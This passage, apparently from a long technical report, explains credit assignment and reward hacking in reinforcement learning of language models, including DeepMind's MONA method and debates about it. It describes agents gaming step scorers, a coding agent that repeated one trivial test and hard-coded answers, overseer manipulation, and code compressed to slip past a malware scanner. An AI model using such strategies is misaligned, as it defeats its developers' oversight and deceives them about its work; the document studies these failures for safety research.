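Suppose a solution has five steps and the first four score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7. The Delta rewards are then 0.1, 0.2, −0.1, 0.7 and 0. Adding up the rewards from any of the first four steps to the end gives that step's original score. From the second step, for example, the sum is 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.7 + 0 = 0.8.

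The same cancellation works for any number of steps. With $\gamma = 1$ and a weight of 1 on the step scores, the return from step $k$ is

$$G_k = (r_k - r_{k+1}) + (r_{k+1} - r_{k+2}) + \dots + (r_{K-2} - r_{K-1}) + r_{K-1} + C = r_k + C$$

Each later score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves only the step's own score and the outcome reward $C$. Delta therefore gives step scores a horizon of one inside an ordinary RL algorithm, while the outcome reward still flows back to every step. (In potential-based shaping, by contrast, what survives the cancellation does not depend on the action.)

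The cancellation is exact only when $\gamma$ is 1, as in Gao and colleagues' proof. With a smaller $\gamma$, high scores on later steps count slightly against earlier ones. Subtracting $\gamma\,r_{k+1}$ instead of $r_{k+1}$ would correct this.

Under Delta, an early step gains nothing from the scores of padding that follows it. But each padding step still earns its own score, so a safe step can be more attractive than a useful one. Suppose the model can either restate the problem, which scores 0.95, or attempt a difficult calculation, which scores 0.7. If a right answer is worth 5, the extra 0.25 for restating outweighs a drop of up to five percentage points in the chance of solving the problem. Clip with a threshold of 0.7 would remove this advantage, because both steps would score zero.

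Gao and colleagues' repairs prevented the collapse, but the repaired step scores improved accuracy only slightly over the outcome reward alone. Their best result on the small model came from applying Clip and then Delta, which gave 31.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 30.3 for Clip alone, 30.7 for Delta alone and 30.6 for the outcome reward alone. Across six Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, adding the repaired step scores to the outcome reward changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 points when the model always chose its most likely next token, and raised it by 0.4 to 1.8 points when the model sampled its answers.

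### Why DeepSeek did without step scores

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models early in its work on R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, but abandoned them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), as summarised in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), explains that it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. The paper adds that a learned scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs its own retraining. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version, on rule-based rewards for the right answer and the right format.

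Cheng and colleagues' experiments support the warning about reward hacking when step scores are the only reward. But DeepSeek's objections, as summarised there, concern the scorer and do not address how much of the problem came from summing the scores. With the same scorer, Cheng and colleagues delayed the failure from update 25 to update 270 by using the minimum step score instead of the sum.

### Step credit in 2026

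Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, train a process reward model without any step labels. They start from the principle that a solution is correct only if every step is correct. After each step, the model estimates the probability that the reasoning so far contains an error. It is trained so that a weighted average of these estimates, with more weight on the highest ones, predicts whether the final answer is wrong. To predict this well, the model has to learn which steps contain the errors.

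Using only the highest estimate did not work because the complete solution is enough to predict whether the answer is wrong. The model learned to judge only the end and gave uninformative scores to earlier steps. The weighted average avoids this by giving every step some influence. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution, the method scored 40.2 out of 100 with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 38.1 for the best comparable method.

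Jia and colleagues tested their scorer on finding errors and choosing among finished solutions, not as a reward in RL, so their results do not show whether a model could game it. They list reward hacking as an open problem. Cheng and colleagues' scorer had also done well on ProcessBench before their model learned to earn high scores from it by writing "Happy Birthday".

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned step scorer brings back the weakness that checking final answers had removed, and proposes checking each step with a program instead. *VeriGate* likewise warns against using learned step scores as the main reward. Zhang regards scores from process reward models and model judges as stand-ins for a step's real contribution unless someone calibrates them, for example by replacing the step and measuring how the outcome changes. Of the 42 credit-assignment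 methods Zhang examined in full, 32 were designed for tasks where intermediate correctness is unavailable or can only be estimated.

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, get step scores from a general-purpose model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. They give it the log of an episode and ask, for each step, whether that step made progress. They then standardise the answers and add them to the usual GRPO advantage:

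$$A_k = A^{\text{GRPO}} + w\,\frac{p_k - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $p_k$ is the judge's probability for step $k$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the probabilities across all attempts at the task, and $w$ is a weight. As with Delta, each step gets credit for its own score only, and the outcome reward reaches every step through the first term. The method raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 66.3 to 90.0 per cent on simulated household tasks, and a variant raised it from 59.1 to 72.2 per cent on a simulated shopping site.

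Fan and colleagues tested for one kind of gaming. They replaced the judge with a simple rule that gave 1 to any valid action that had an effect and was not a repeat, and 0 to everything else. The agent learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule but did nothing for the task. After 60 rounds of training it succeeded in 11.4 per cent of episodes, against 37.1 per cent with no step credit and 72.1 per cent with the judge, in one run of each. Under the judge, such idle actions fell from 23 to 3 per cent of all steps. A programmatic check may therefore confirm that an action had an effect without establishing that it was useful. All these runs kept the outcome reward, so they do not show whether the judge would work as the only source of reward, the condition under which Cheng and colleagues' scorer failed.

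The shopping task showed the risk of a short horizon. An untrained agent mostly buys the wrong product, so the judge gave purchases an average score of 0.08, compared with 0.46 for searches. When each step was credited only for its own score, the agent learned to browse more and buy less. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches. The step scores then helped the agent choose the right product, and the outcome reward taught it when to buy.

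Even so, credit for an early step in this method can depend on what happens later. The judge has access to whether the episode succeeded, and its instructions for the shopping task include using that information. A search may therefore score higher because the purchase that followed was right. This influence was small on the household tasks, where the kind of action explained several times more of the variation in scores than the outcome did. But setting the horizon to one in the formula cannot exclude later results that the judge has already used in its scores.

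## The MONA proposal to train on one step at a time

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a method from Google DeepMind, keeps later results out of both the training formula and the scores. Farquhar and colleagues published it in January 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML that year. Training adjusts each action using only the reward for that step, but this reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task.

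Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for cases where nobody can recognise the bad behaviour. Developers usually patch reward hacking by changing the reward once they notice a problem. This works only if they can tell that something went wrong, find a fix that doesn't break the agent, and replace the agent before it does serious harm. Farquhar and colleagues expect future agents to find strategies that people cannot follow well enough to judge. Their blog post about MONA compares the strategies people can evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight at night. Many oversight researchers try to widen this area, whereas MONA removes the training pressure for the agent to leave it.

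### Three training objectives

Let $r^I$ be the instantaneous reward, which the task itself gives for a step, and let $r^A$ be the approval reward, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In situation $s_t$, each method trains the agent to choose the action $a$ that maximises a different quantity. ($\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the ways the episode might continue.)

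| Method | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | $r^I(s_t, a) + \mathbb{E}\,[\gamma\, r^I_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r^I_{t+2} + \dots]$ |
| Myopic optimisation | $r^I(s_t, a)$ |
| MONA | $r^I(s_t, a) + r^A(s_t, a)$ |

In the flood-defence example, suppose the overseer thinks a report should mention the streets that would still flood. The overseer therefore gives the easy outline an approval of 0.1 and the thorough one 0.6. Careful fact-finding gets approval of 0.5 and careless fact-finding 0.1. Careless fact-finding would lower the score of a report based on the easy outline from 1 to 0.6. With $\gamma = 1$, the actions receive the following credit.

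| | Ordinary RL | Myopic optimisation | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy outline | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Thorough outline | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Careful fact-finding | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Careless fact-finding | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |

Only MONA trains the agent to write the thorough outline and to find facts carefully, and it does so because the overseer's numbers are sensible. An overseer who strongly preferred short outlines would have taught the agent to write them.

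Under MONA, an agent learns to prepare for later steps only because an overseer rewarded preparation that made sense at the time. It can still learn long plans if each step looks good to the overseer. The overseer need not have thought of these plans, since the agent can propose a new idea and explain why it would work.

The overseer must base approval on how good the action seems, not on what happened afterwards. The overseer may ask the agent for an explanation or spend weeks researching the likely effects, but must not wait for the result. This rules out automatic step labels based on whether a model can finish the solution. In practice, the overseer can give each step a single score without separating $r^I$ from $r^A$.

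### Splitting the recorded episodes

MONA requires only a small change to an existing training program. The agent works through complete episodes, as in ordinary RL. The program then splits each episode into single-step episodes, adds the approval reward to each step's reward (unless the reward already includes it), and runs a normal policy gradient update.

One recorded attempt at the flood report becomes three short episodes. In the first, the agent gets the assignment and writes an outline. In the second, it gets the outline and looks up facts. In the third, it gets the outline and the facts and writes the report. The agent still learns to write a high-scoring report from its own outline, but the report's score no longer affects the credit for the outline.

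Splitting the episodes also blocks the indirect influence of the value function. Nothing follows in a single-step episode, so the one-step surprise becomes

$$\delta_t = r^I_t + r^A_t - V(s_t)$$

where $V$ now predicts only the reward for the current step.

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary RL with MONA on a coding task, on loan decisions and in a small gridworld. They gave both methods the same rewards, so the only difference was whether training credited earlier steps with later rewards. Ordinary RL learned a multi-step hack in all three settings, while MONA did not learn one in any of them.

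### What an action has reason to influence

Farquhar and colleagues also explain the difference with a causal influence diagram, which has a node for every action, situation and reward, and arrows from each node to the nodes it directly affects. An agent has an incentive to control a node if it could do better on its objective by controlling that node directly. In these diagrams, the agent has this incentive for every node on a path of arrows from the action to a reward that counts towards the objective.

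The outline affects which facts the agent looks for, the facts affect the report, and the report affects the final score. Under ordinary RL, the final score counts when training the choice of outline, so the agent has an incentive to choose an outline that controls every later situation and reward. MONA ignores the outline's effect on the final score and counts only the outline's instantaneous reward and approval. The agent therefore has an incentive to control only these two rewards and the situation that the outline immediately creates.

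Farquhar and colleagues prove this by checking the paths in the diagram, so the result holds only if the diagram is right. The diagram has no arrow from later situations back to the approval for an earlier action. If the overseer waited to read the report before approving the outline, the diagram would need that arrow, and the agent would again have an incentive to shape the report's score through its outline.

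The agent also still has an incentive to influence the overseer's judgement of the current step, for instance by arguing persuasively for a poor outline. But it no longer has an incentive to make the overseer more generous in later steps.

Removing the incentive for a hack does not create an incentive against it. If the overseer scored both outlines equally, training would favour neither, and the agent might keep its old habits. Daniel Filan raised this problem with David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, in episode 43 of Filan's podcast AXRP (June 2025). Lindner expects honest preparation to score somewhat higher in practice, because the first steps of a hack often look odd to a person. Training can then favour the honest version even if the overseer's scores are noisy.

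### Ideal approval and expert approval

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can in principle do as well as ordinary RL. Let $V^*(s)$ be the return that the best possible policy would get from situation $s$, and suppose the approval for an action is the expected value of $V^*$ in the next situation, $s'$. With $\gamma = 1$, the agent then maximises

$$r^I(s, a) + \mathbb{E}\,[V^*(s')]$$

This is the return from taking action $a$ and acting perfectly from then on. An agent that maximises it in every situation follows the best policy for the original reward.

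But the original reward may be the wrong one. The best policy scores 1 on the report after an easy outline and 0.5 after a thorough one. Ideal approval would therefore be 1 for the easy outline and 0.5 for the thorough one, giving them credits of 1.2 and 0.8, the same as under ordinary RL. Filan makes the general point that MONA with this approval does the same thing as ordinary RL.

A human overseer is more likely to judge an action by how well an expert could continue from there. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the expert's expected return from the next situation, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert from every situation. At each step, the agent picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. The expert's own choice is among the options, so the agent's choice cannot be worse. By the policy improvement theorem, a standard result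 in RL, the agent still does at least as well as the expert when it chooses this way at every step.

Suppose an expert usually phones the council for flood data and scores 0.6 on average. If she started with a database search, which she seldom thinks of, she would score 0.8. An agent trained to imitate her would phone the council, while one trained with MONA would search the database. Farquhar and colleagues describe MONA as a one-step improvement on the expert and imitation as a "0-step" improvement.

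This result also measures success by the original reward. An honest expert given the easy outline would cover all its headings and score 1, so approval based on the expert's expected score would still favour the easy outline. To prevent the hack, the overseer has to judge whether the outline helps with the real task rather than predict the score.

### Earlier proposals and RLHF

Lindner told Filan that the ideas behind MONA were not new. In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which choose the action an overseer would approve of instead of the one with the best predicted outcome. Farquhar and colleagues describe their approval reward as a formal, testable version of a similar idea.

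In 2020, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed decoupled approval to remove incentives to tamper with feedback. Like MONA, it guides the agent with signals other than its own future reward, though Farquhar and colleagues think it needs stronger assumptions than MONA does. Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt (2022) used causal diagrams in their work on path-specific objectives, which exclude some of the ways an action can affect the reward.

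The DeepMind team had set out to study process supervision. According to Lindner, some researchers had used that term for exactly what MONA does, before the term's meaning shifted. He guessed that the name MONA might keep its meaning for about two years.

The best-known method similar to MONA is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train chatbots on people's ratings. RLHF usually optimises one response at a time. A person or a reward model judges each response, and training does not credit it for ratings later in the conversation. Lindner therefore called RLHF "kind of MONA already".

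MONA differs more from ordinary RL on longer tasks. A developer using ordinary RL might let an agent do research for a day and score the final result. With MONA, the developer might stop the agent after an hour and judge whether its approach is good. Like RLHF, MONA does not prevent single-step hacks such as sycophancy.

### When the overseer imagines the future

Richard Ngo argued against myopic training in 2020, before the term MONA existed. If an overseer judges an action by imagining its consequences, the agent might manipulate the overseer through those imagined consequences. In his example, an AI system has to write a bestselling novel and receives approval one paragraph at a time. It plans a book that contains pro-AI propaganda. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the rest of the book, is persuaded by the imagined propaganda and approves. Training then strengthens the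 plan to manipulate the overseer, even though the only reward used in training is the one for the first paragraph.

One objection is that nobody can imagine a book in enough detail to fall for its propaganda. Ngo answered that an overseer with this limitation could not train a very capable agent either. For example, to approve the right nuts and bolts for a rocket months before launch, an overseer has to foresee how they will be used. He thought it unlikely that an overseer could predict outcomes in enough detail for engineering but not in enough detail to be manipulated.

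He also pointed out that a long-horizon agent can learn the same behaviour as a myopic one. For any approval function $M$, ordinary RL has the same best policy if the reward is

$$R(s, a, s') = M(s, a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s', a')$$

This resembles Gao and colleagues' Delta, except that it subtracts the best available next score instead of the score the next step actually received. The later scores cancel in the same way, and the best achievable return from an action equals its approval. Ngo took this to mean that a horizon of one does not by itself make an agent safe.

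Rohin Shah, who later became MONA's senior author, agreed that giving approval is harder than rewarding good outcomes, and that myopic training need not produce an agent that thinks only one step ahead. But he thought a small mistake in a reward for outcomes could make a disastrous strategy score highest, while a small mistake in approval was unlikely to do so. In the boat race, a person judging each action would not have approved of driving in circles. He also saw no reason to convert approval into Ngo's equivalent reward, because the agent would then have to work out again which actions deserve credit.

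Ngo replied that if an overseer can recognise circling as bad, the overseer can penalise it under ordinary RL too. The two traced their disagreement to whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought they could, since people often act on habits and rules of thumb. He also assumed the overseer would be more capable than the agent, for example because AI systems would debate each action before a human judge. Ngo thought an agent with truly new strategies would need feedback based on their results.

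Shah also suggested in 2020 that the overseer could watch the whole episode before approving each action. Ngo objected that this would bring back the incentive for multi-step manipulation. MONA's rule against using actual outcomes is consistent with Ngo's objection.

When Filan put the novel example to Lindner in 2025, Lindner accepted that an agent with the best possible policy under MONA might carry out a multi-step hack. He argued that training was unlikely to find that policy, because training moves in small steps and does not reward the early stages of a hack for what they make possible later. Filan answered with a hypothetical case in which training does lead to a hack. An AI system that makes chemicals happens to produce one that leaves people slightly woozy and generous. The overseer imagines taking it, foresees giving a high rating and approves now, so training pushes the system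 towards stronger versions. Lindner did not object to the logic and said that the final reward had leaked into the approval.

Filan then described when this leak occurs. It depends on what the overseer can foresee.

| Foresees the high final reward | Sees that the route to it is bad | Effect on approval |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No extra approval for preparing the hack |
| Yes | Yes | Overseer disapproves |
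| Yes | No | Overseer approves, and training teaches the hack |

An overseer who only asks whether an outline would help the town gives the easy outline no extra credit, and one who sees the trick marks it down. The danger is that an overseer who has noticed that short outlines tend to lead to high-scoring reports, but hasn't asked why, may reward the easy outline.

Lindner thought this middle case was unlikely for a person, who would have to predict the future well and still miss what was wrong with the path. Filan gave the counterexample of an agent that sets up a company or a computer program to pursue some target. The overseer can see that the company will probably reach the target, but not how. Lindner replied that designers would have to avoid this kind of approval, but said he had no general method for doing so.

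An automatic scorer can fall into the middle case more easily than a person can. A model trained only to predict success from past outcomes may learn that an action leads to high reward without representing anything wrong with how the action achieves it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore warn designers against inferring approval from outcomes. Following this advice removes this source of error, but an overseer can still make the same mistake through reasoning.

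### Move 37 and the cost in capability

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who later considered it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues write that such a move would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, because an overseer would not have foreseen its value.

In Go, the reward is winning, so a strange move that wins more games is a good move. In a task with a faulty reward, a strange strategy with a high score may be a discovery or a hack, and people may be unable to tell which. MONA gives up some discoveries to avoid the hacks. Its agents will almost always earn less of the measured reward than agents trained by ordinary RL, which maximises that reward directly. In the coding experiment, however, the MONA agent did better on independent tests because the measured reward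 was misleading.

Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that move 37 was out of reach. When Lee returned to the board, he took the move seriously, and the commentators found it unusual but not foolish. A strong player's approval might therefore have been high enough. Some opening moves that AI programs later introduced are harder cases because they look bad until someone plays them out for about ten moves.

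To measure the loss, he proposed training a Go program with approval based on a good amateur's judgement and seeing how much stronger than the amateur it becomes. The result about expert approval guarantees that a perfectly trained program would be at least as strong as the amateur, but does not establish how much stronger it would be. Lindner liked the proposal but did not think DeepMind should fund it at that point.

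Lindner nevertheless expects MONA to allow agents that are well beyond human ability, because judging an idea is often easier than having it. For example, he can recognise that a student's research proposal is good even if he would not have thought of it himself. Ngo's 2020 argument suggests a limit to this advantage. An overseer often cannot tell whether an email was good until the reply arrives. With ordinary RL, the agent can be rewarded later, when a good reply comes, but under MONA the overseer has to judge the email before knowing the reply.

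Collecting approval also costs money, and Lindner thought this would probably outweigh any savings from the slightly lower computation that training on single steps may need. However, MONA sometimes learned from fewer attempts in his team's experiments, because once the agent had learned good first steps, it spent more of its time exploring from good positions.

### How long a step should be

MONA cannot prevent a hack that fits inside one step, so the designer has to decide how much the agent may do before the overseer next evaluates it. Many tasks have natural steps, such as one turn in a conversation or one request to a website. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making the step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and safely below the size at which the agent could cause unacceptable harm.

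Within those limits, longer steps are better because they give the agent more room to find good strategies. Lindner suggested choosing the longest step in which the agent could neither do catastrophic harm nor set up a plan from which people could not recover. Finding that length would require thinking carefully about possible attacks and testing how well the overseer judges steps of different lengths. Giving the overseer AI assistance might allow longer steps. For a strongly superhuman agent, the safe length might be very short, and Farquhar and colleagues do not know how short.

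Very small steps have drawbacks. In a comment on the blog post, a co-author discussed an agent that books restaurant tables on a computer. If each step were a single click, the overseer might carelessly approve a click on the menu page, then approve the click that goes back. The agent would be inefficient but still useful. The co-author suggested letting the agent take perhaps 100 such actions per step and showing the overseer the screen that appears right after. This relaxes the rule against looking at consequences, but only for the step's immediate result. The agent could then shape that result to win approval, which is a single-step hack.

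### Other sources of bad behaviour

Farquhar and colleagues suggest dealing with single-step hacks by combining MONA with methods that improve the overseer's judgement. They add in their blog post that a single step gives the agent less scope to do damage.

Multi-step hacks also remain possible. The steps of a hack might happen to look best to the overseer, or an agent with goals from its earlier training might act now to commit itself to pursuing them later. One reader compared the steps to generations in an economic model. Each generation cares only about its own welfare, but it can foresee what the next will do and may try to limit its choices. One of the post's authors agreed that such conflicts could arise if the overseer were bad enough.

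In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and patch reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They advised better monitoring first, except when a developer cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures and does not trust the monitor to catch them all.

The MONA proposal gives the example of an agent that earns money by sending emails with ransomware. A scanner detects the malicious code, and the developer penalises the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm. Under ordinary RL, a capable agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because the attack still brings in money later. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no reward unless the overseer thinks it useful. The proposal compares training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant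 bacteria alive.

No AI developer appears to have reported using MONA to train a released model since then. Yang and colleagues describe a common practice that is the opposite of MONA, in which actions receive credit from the complete episode and $\gamma = 1$. When a reader asked in 2025 why companies had not adopted MONA if it worked, a MONA co-author replied that it often lowers the measured reward and that serious reward hacking was still rare. By then, the core team had moved on to other work.

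Heath (2026) replaced the ideal overseer with a learned one in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, an independent follow-up in the gridworld. The best run showed no reward hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under ideal approval in the original experiment. That run had 1,536 training steps, while the original had about a million, so too little training may explain much of the gap.

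## A coding agent that writes its own tests

In the flood-defence example, the agent's own outline helped set the standard for its report. Farquhar and colleagues recreated this situation in one of their three MONA experiments. A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code, and earned reward when the code passed those tests. The experiment represents future tasks where a developer cannot check the result directly and relies on the agent to help define success.

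### Ten tests, then the code

The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In the first step, it received a short Python problem, such as writing a function that decides whether a triangle is isosceles, and wrote ten tests. Each test runs the function on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected answer. In the second step, the agent received the problem and its tests and wrote the function.

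A frozen copy of the same model scored the tests. It was instructed to give each test 1 point if the input was valid and the expected answer correct, 0.3 points if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. The test reward was the average score over all the tests. The instructions did not mention coverage, which is how much of the problem the tests check as a set. The code reward was the fraction of the agent's tests that the code passed, minus 0.002 per character, a penalty of 0.2 to 1.0 for a typical answer. The test reward had a weight of 0.1 relative to the code reward.

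Farquhar and colleagues started with a public collection, Mostly Basic Python Problems. Many of its problems were ambiguous or came with wrong tests, so the researchers had a larger Gemini model rewrite them and invent new ones. The model also wrote 20 solutions to each problem, and the researchers dropped any problem whose solutions disagreed too much. That left 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, each with at least ten reference tests that did not affect the agent's reward.

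Gemini 1.5 Flash was already good at such problems, which left little for RL to improve. The prompt therefore told the model that it was a "bad programmer" whose task was to write an incorrect solution. Farquhar and colleagues think this subtly affected what the agent tried and learned. Without the prompt, they write, ordinary RL still learns the hack and MONA still does not, but the MONA agent learns nothing new. In early versions of the experiment, the model tried to hack so rarely that both methods learned honest behaviour.

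They ran ordinary RL and MONA ten times each, with the same rewards but different random seeds.

### From narrow tests to one test repeated ten times

At the start of training, the agent's tests were mostly correct but somewhat narrow, and its code contained obvious mistakes. For example, code meant to return the smaller of two numbers returned the larger.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents wrote better code, but their tests had begun to differ. One problem was to write a function that capitalises the first and last letter of every word in a string. The ordinary RL agent tested it only on single words and an empty string. The MONA agent also used whole sentences, single letters and a string containing only a space. The ordinary RL agent's code was still correct, and its training curves did not yet clearly show any hacking.

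By about step 500, the ordinary RL agent was clearly hacking its reward. On a problem that required sorting a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, with the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as input. Its code returned the input unchanged and passed all ten tests. The MONA agent called Python's built-in sorting function instead.

The built-in function would have passed the ten repeated tests too, but calling it takes eight more characters, which adds 0.016 to the length penalty. Farquhar and colleagues think the penalty made the hack especially strong on this problem. Later in training, the ordinary RL agent settled on repeating one test and writing code that always returned the same value. Lindner gave Filan the example of a counting problem where the only test is an empty list with the answer 0, and the code returns 0 whatever the input.

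Ordinary RL ended with a higher measured reward than MONA, but its code did badly on the held-out reference tests, where MONA's did better. A developer who could see only the measured reward would have chosen the wrong agent. Farquhar and colleagues also checked that agents under both methods had tried multi-step hacks during training, so MONA's agent did not avoid the hack merely because it never came across it.

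### Why the test reward could not prevent the hack

Suppose thorough tests get a score of 0.95 and the agent's code passes 60 per cent of them, while trivial tests get 0.85 and the code passes them all. Ignoring the length penalty, the credit for writing each set of tests is as follows.

| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Test reward (score × 0.1) | 0.095 | 0.085 |
| Code reward | 0.6 | 1.0 |
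| Credit under ordinary RL | 0.695 | 1.085 |
| Credit under one-step training | 0.095 | 0.085 |

In this example, the scorer ranks the tests correctly. Ordinary RL still favours the trivial tests because they make the later reward much easier to earn, while one-step training favours the thorough ones.

A designer might try to fix ordinary RL by giving the test reward a larger weight, $w$. Thorough tests then win only if

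$$0.95w + 0.6 > 0.85w + 1.0$$

which requires a weight above 4, or 40 times the weight in the experiment. If trivial tests also allowed the code to be 100 characters shorter, the length penalty would add 0.2 to their advantage and the weight would have to exceed 6. If the scorer preferred thorough tests by only 0.01 instead of 0.1, the original threshold of 4 would become 40. The designer cannot know these gaps in advance, and they change as the agent learns. Under one-step training, thorough tests come out ahead at any positive weight, provided the scorer prefers them at all.

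### What if trivial tests scored just as well?

That condition makes Filan's point relevant again, because one-step training does not favour one action over another with the same score. A trivial test can be perfectly valid and correct, and the scorer was instructed to assess only those two qualities.

Taken literally, the instructions even favour trivial tests, because the expected answer is easier to get wrong when the input is difficult. Nine correct tests and one with a wrong expected answer average 0.93, while ten copies of a correct trivial test average 1. The MONA agent made this kind of mistake in the capitalisation problem, where one of its whole-sentence tests had the wrong expected answer.

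Lindner replied that even with equal scores, a model would not initially be inclined to write trivial tests, and training would not push it towards them. Filan doubted this, since trivial tests are the shortest and simplest to write. Lindner added that the scorer probably favoured more comprehensive tests, as well as judging correctness. He thought this was the main reason the MONA agent avoided trivial tests, but said that his team had not run a version that rewarded only correctness.

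The scorer's instructions may have encouraged this preference, since they described the final score as the test suite's "overall quality and effectiveness". Lindner considered such a scorer more realistic than one that only checks correctness. It was meant to represent a person who cannot fully judge the tests but would find ten copies of the same test odd.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) offers some support for his first reply. It examined 261,566 tests written by a large Qwen model, and only 166, or 0.06 per cent, contained a check that can never fail. Models therefore seldom begin with completely empty tests, though this figure does not cover real tests that are too easy, and it comes from a model that was not being trained on a test reward at the time.

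*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to the version that Lindner's team did not run. The researchers trained one model to write code and another to write tests. The test writer's reward normally combined the validity of its tests with how often the code failed them. A test was valid if it ran, differed from the other tests in its set and had the correct expected answer. When the researchers rewarded validity alone, the test writer converged on trivial tests.

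That test writer received no credit for the coder's success, so a long horizon cannot explain the result. Rewarding correctness was enough to favour easy tests. The test writer was a smaller model than in the MONA experiment, and the answers were checked against a reference solution rather than by a language model. Even so, the result counts against Lindner's first reply and makes his second more important. One-step training probably worked in the MONA experiment because the scorer favoured thorough tests without being told to.

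As Lindner pointed out, both methods used the same scorer, so the comparison between them still holds. The scorer's preference was strong enough to guide an agent with a horizon of one, but too weak to outweigh the later reward for passing easy tests.

### Code that looks up the answers

Even with thorough tests, the agent can cheat in the second step. It sees the tests before it writes the code, so it can hard-code the expected answer for each test input. This is a single-step hack, which MONA does not address. Lindner said that this sometimes happened in the experiments, and more often under ordinary RL, though he did not know why.

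The length penalty is meant to prevent the agent from special-casing the tests. Ten special cases of 30 characters each would incur a penalty of 0.6, which is more than the penalty for an honest solution to most basic problems. But if a problem needed 500 characters of honest code, the special cases would incur a smaller penalty. The length penalty also makes the multi-step hack more attractive under ordinary RL, because when all ten tests are the same, the agent needs only one stored answer and can write very short code.

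Another way to prevent this hack is to have the agent write the code without seeing the tests.

### Rewarding tests that catch wrong code

Several groups have trained models to write both code and tests, mostly to get better code, and they also had to deal with models writing easy tests. They usually changed the reward for the tests and kept the horizon the same.

CURE, a method from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, uses one model in both roles. For each problem, the model writes 16 solutions and, separately, 16 tests, and the training program runs every solution against every test. Existing ground-truth tests determine which solutions are correct. The reward for a generated test $u$ is then

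$$R(u) = \begin{cases} \text{number of wrong solutions that fail } u & \text{if all correct solutions pass } u \\ -(\text{number of wrong solutions that pass } u) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose 6 of the 16 solutions are correct. A trivial test that all 16 pass earns 0. A test earns 8 if all 6 correct solutions pass it and 8 of the 10 wrong ones fail. It earns −3 if one correct solution fails it and 3 wrong ones pass.

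The reward comes from an analysis of how to choose the best solution by counting passed tests. With enough tests, a correct solution will almost certainly pass more of them than a wrong one if

$$\mu = p\,(1 - a) - (1 - p)\,b$$

is above zero. Here $p$ is the share of generated tests that are correct, $a$ is the chance that a wrong solution passes a correct test, and $b$ is the chance that it passes an incorrect one. A model that writes only trivial, correct tests has $p = 1$ and $a = 1$, so $\mu$ is 0. Its tests are perfectly accurate and useless for choosing between solutions.

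The CURE paper warned that a simpler reward, which equals 1 whenever all correct solutions pass a test, would encourage trivial tests. After 100 training steps with this reward on a 14-billion-parameter model, wrong solutions passed correct tests 42.2 per cent of the time, compared with 36.5 per cent under the full reward. They passed incorrect tests 14.7 per cent of the time, compared with 9.1 per cent. The simpler reward thus made the tests more permissive, though wrong solutions still failed more often than they passed.

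Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, call this drift towards easy tests "permissiveness collapse". Their method, CoVer, rewards a test for the information it gives about which solutions are good. It compares whether each solution passes the test, $e$, with the share of ground-truth tests that the solution passes, $v$:

$$I = \sum_{e,v} P(e,v)\,\log\frac{P(e,v)}{P(e)\,P(v)}$$

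If every solution passes the test, or every solution fails it, the fraction inside the logarithm is always 1 and the reward is 0. A test that better solutions tend to fail also gets a reward of 0, however informative it is. The researchers score each solution by the share of ground-truth tests it passes, instead of marking it right or wrong, because almost no solution passes them all early in training.

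With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 35.94 per cent on five coding benchmarks, up from 30.18 before training. When Nunez and Najafirad used a simpler reward, which gave 1 for any test that all correct solutions passed, the average was 33.91. Training only the coder gave 33.51. Two full runs of their method differed by 0.61 points, so its improvement over the simpler reward is probably real, but the simpler reward may be no better than training only the coder.

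Both methods depend on ground-truth tests, which the developer in the MONA experiment is supposed to lack. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey, notes that CURE, which needs no reference code, still uses ground-truth tests to label the generated programs. Those tests also provide the coder's reward in both methods, so an easy generated test never increases that reward.

### Setting the test writer against the coder

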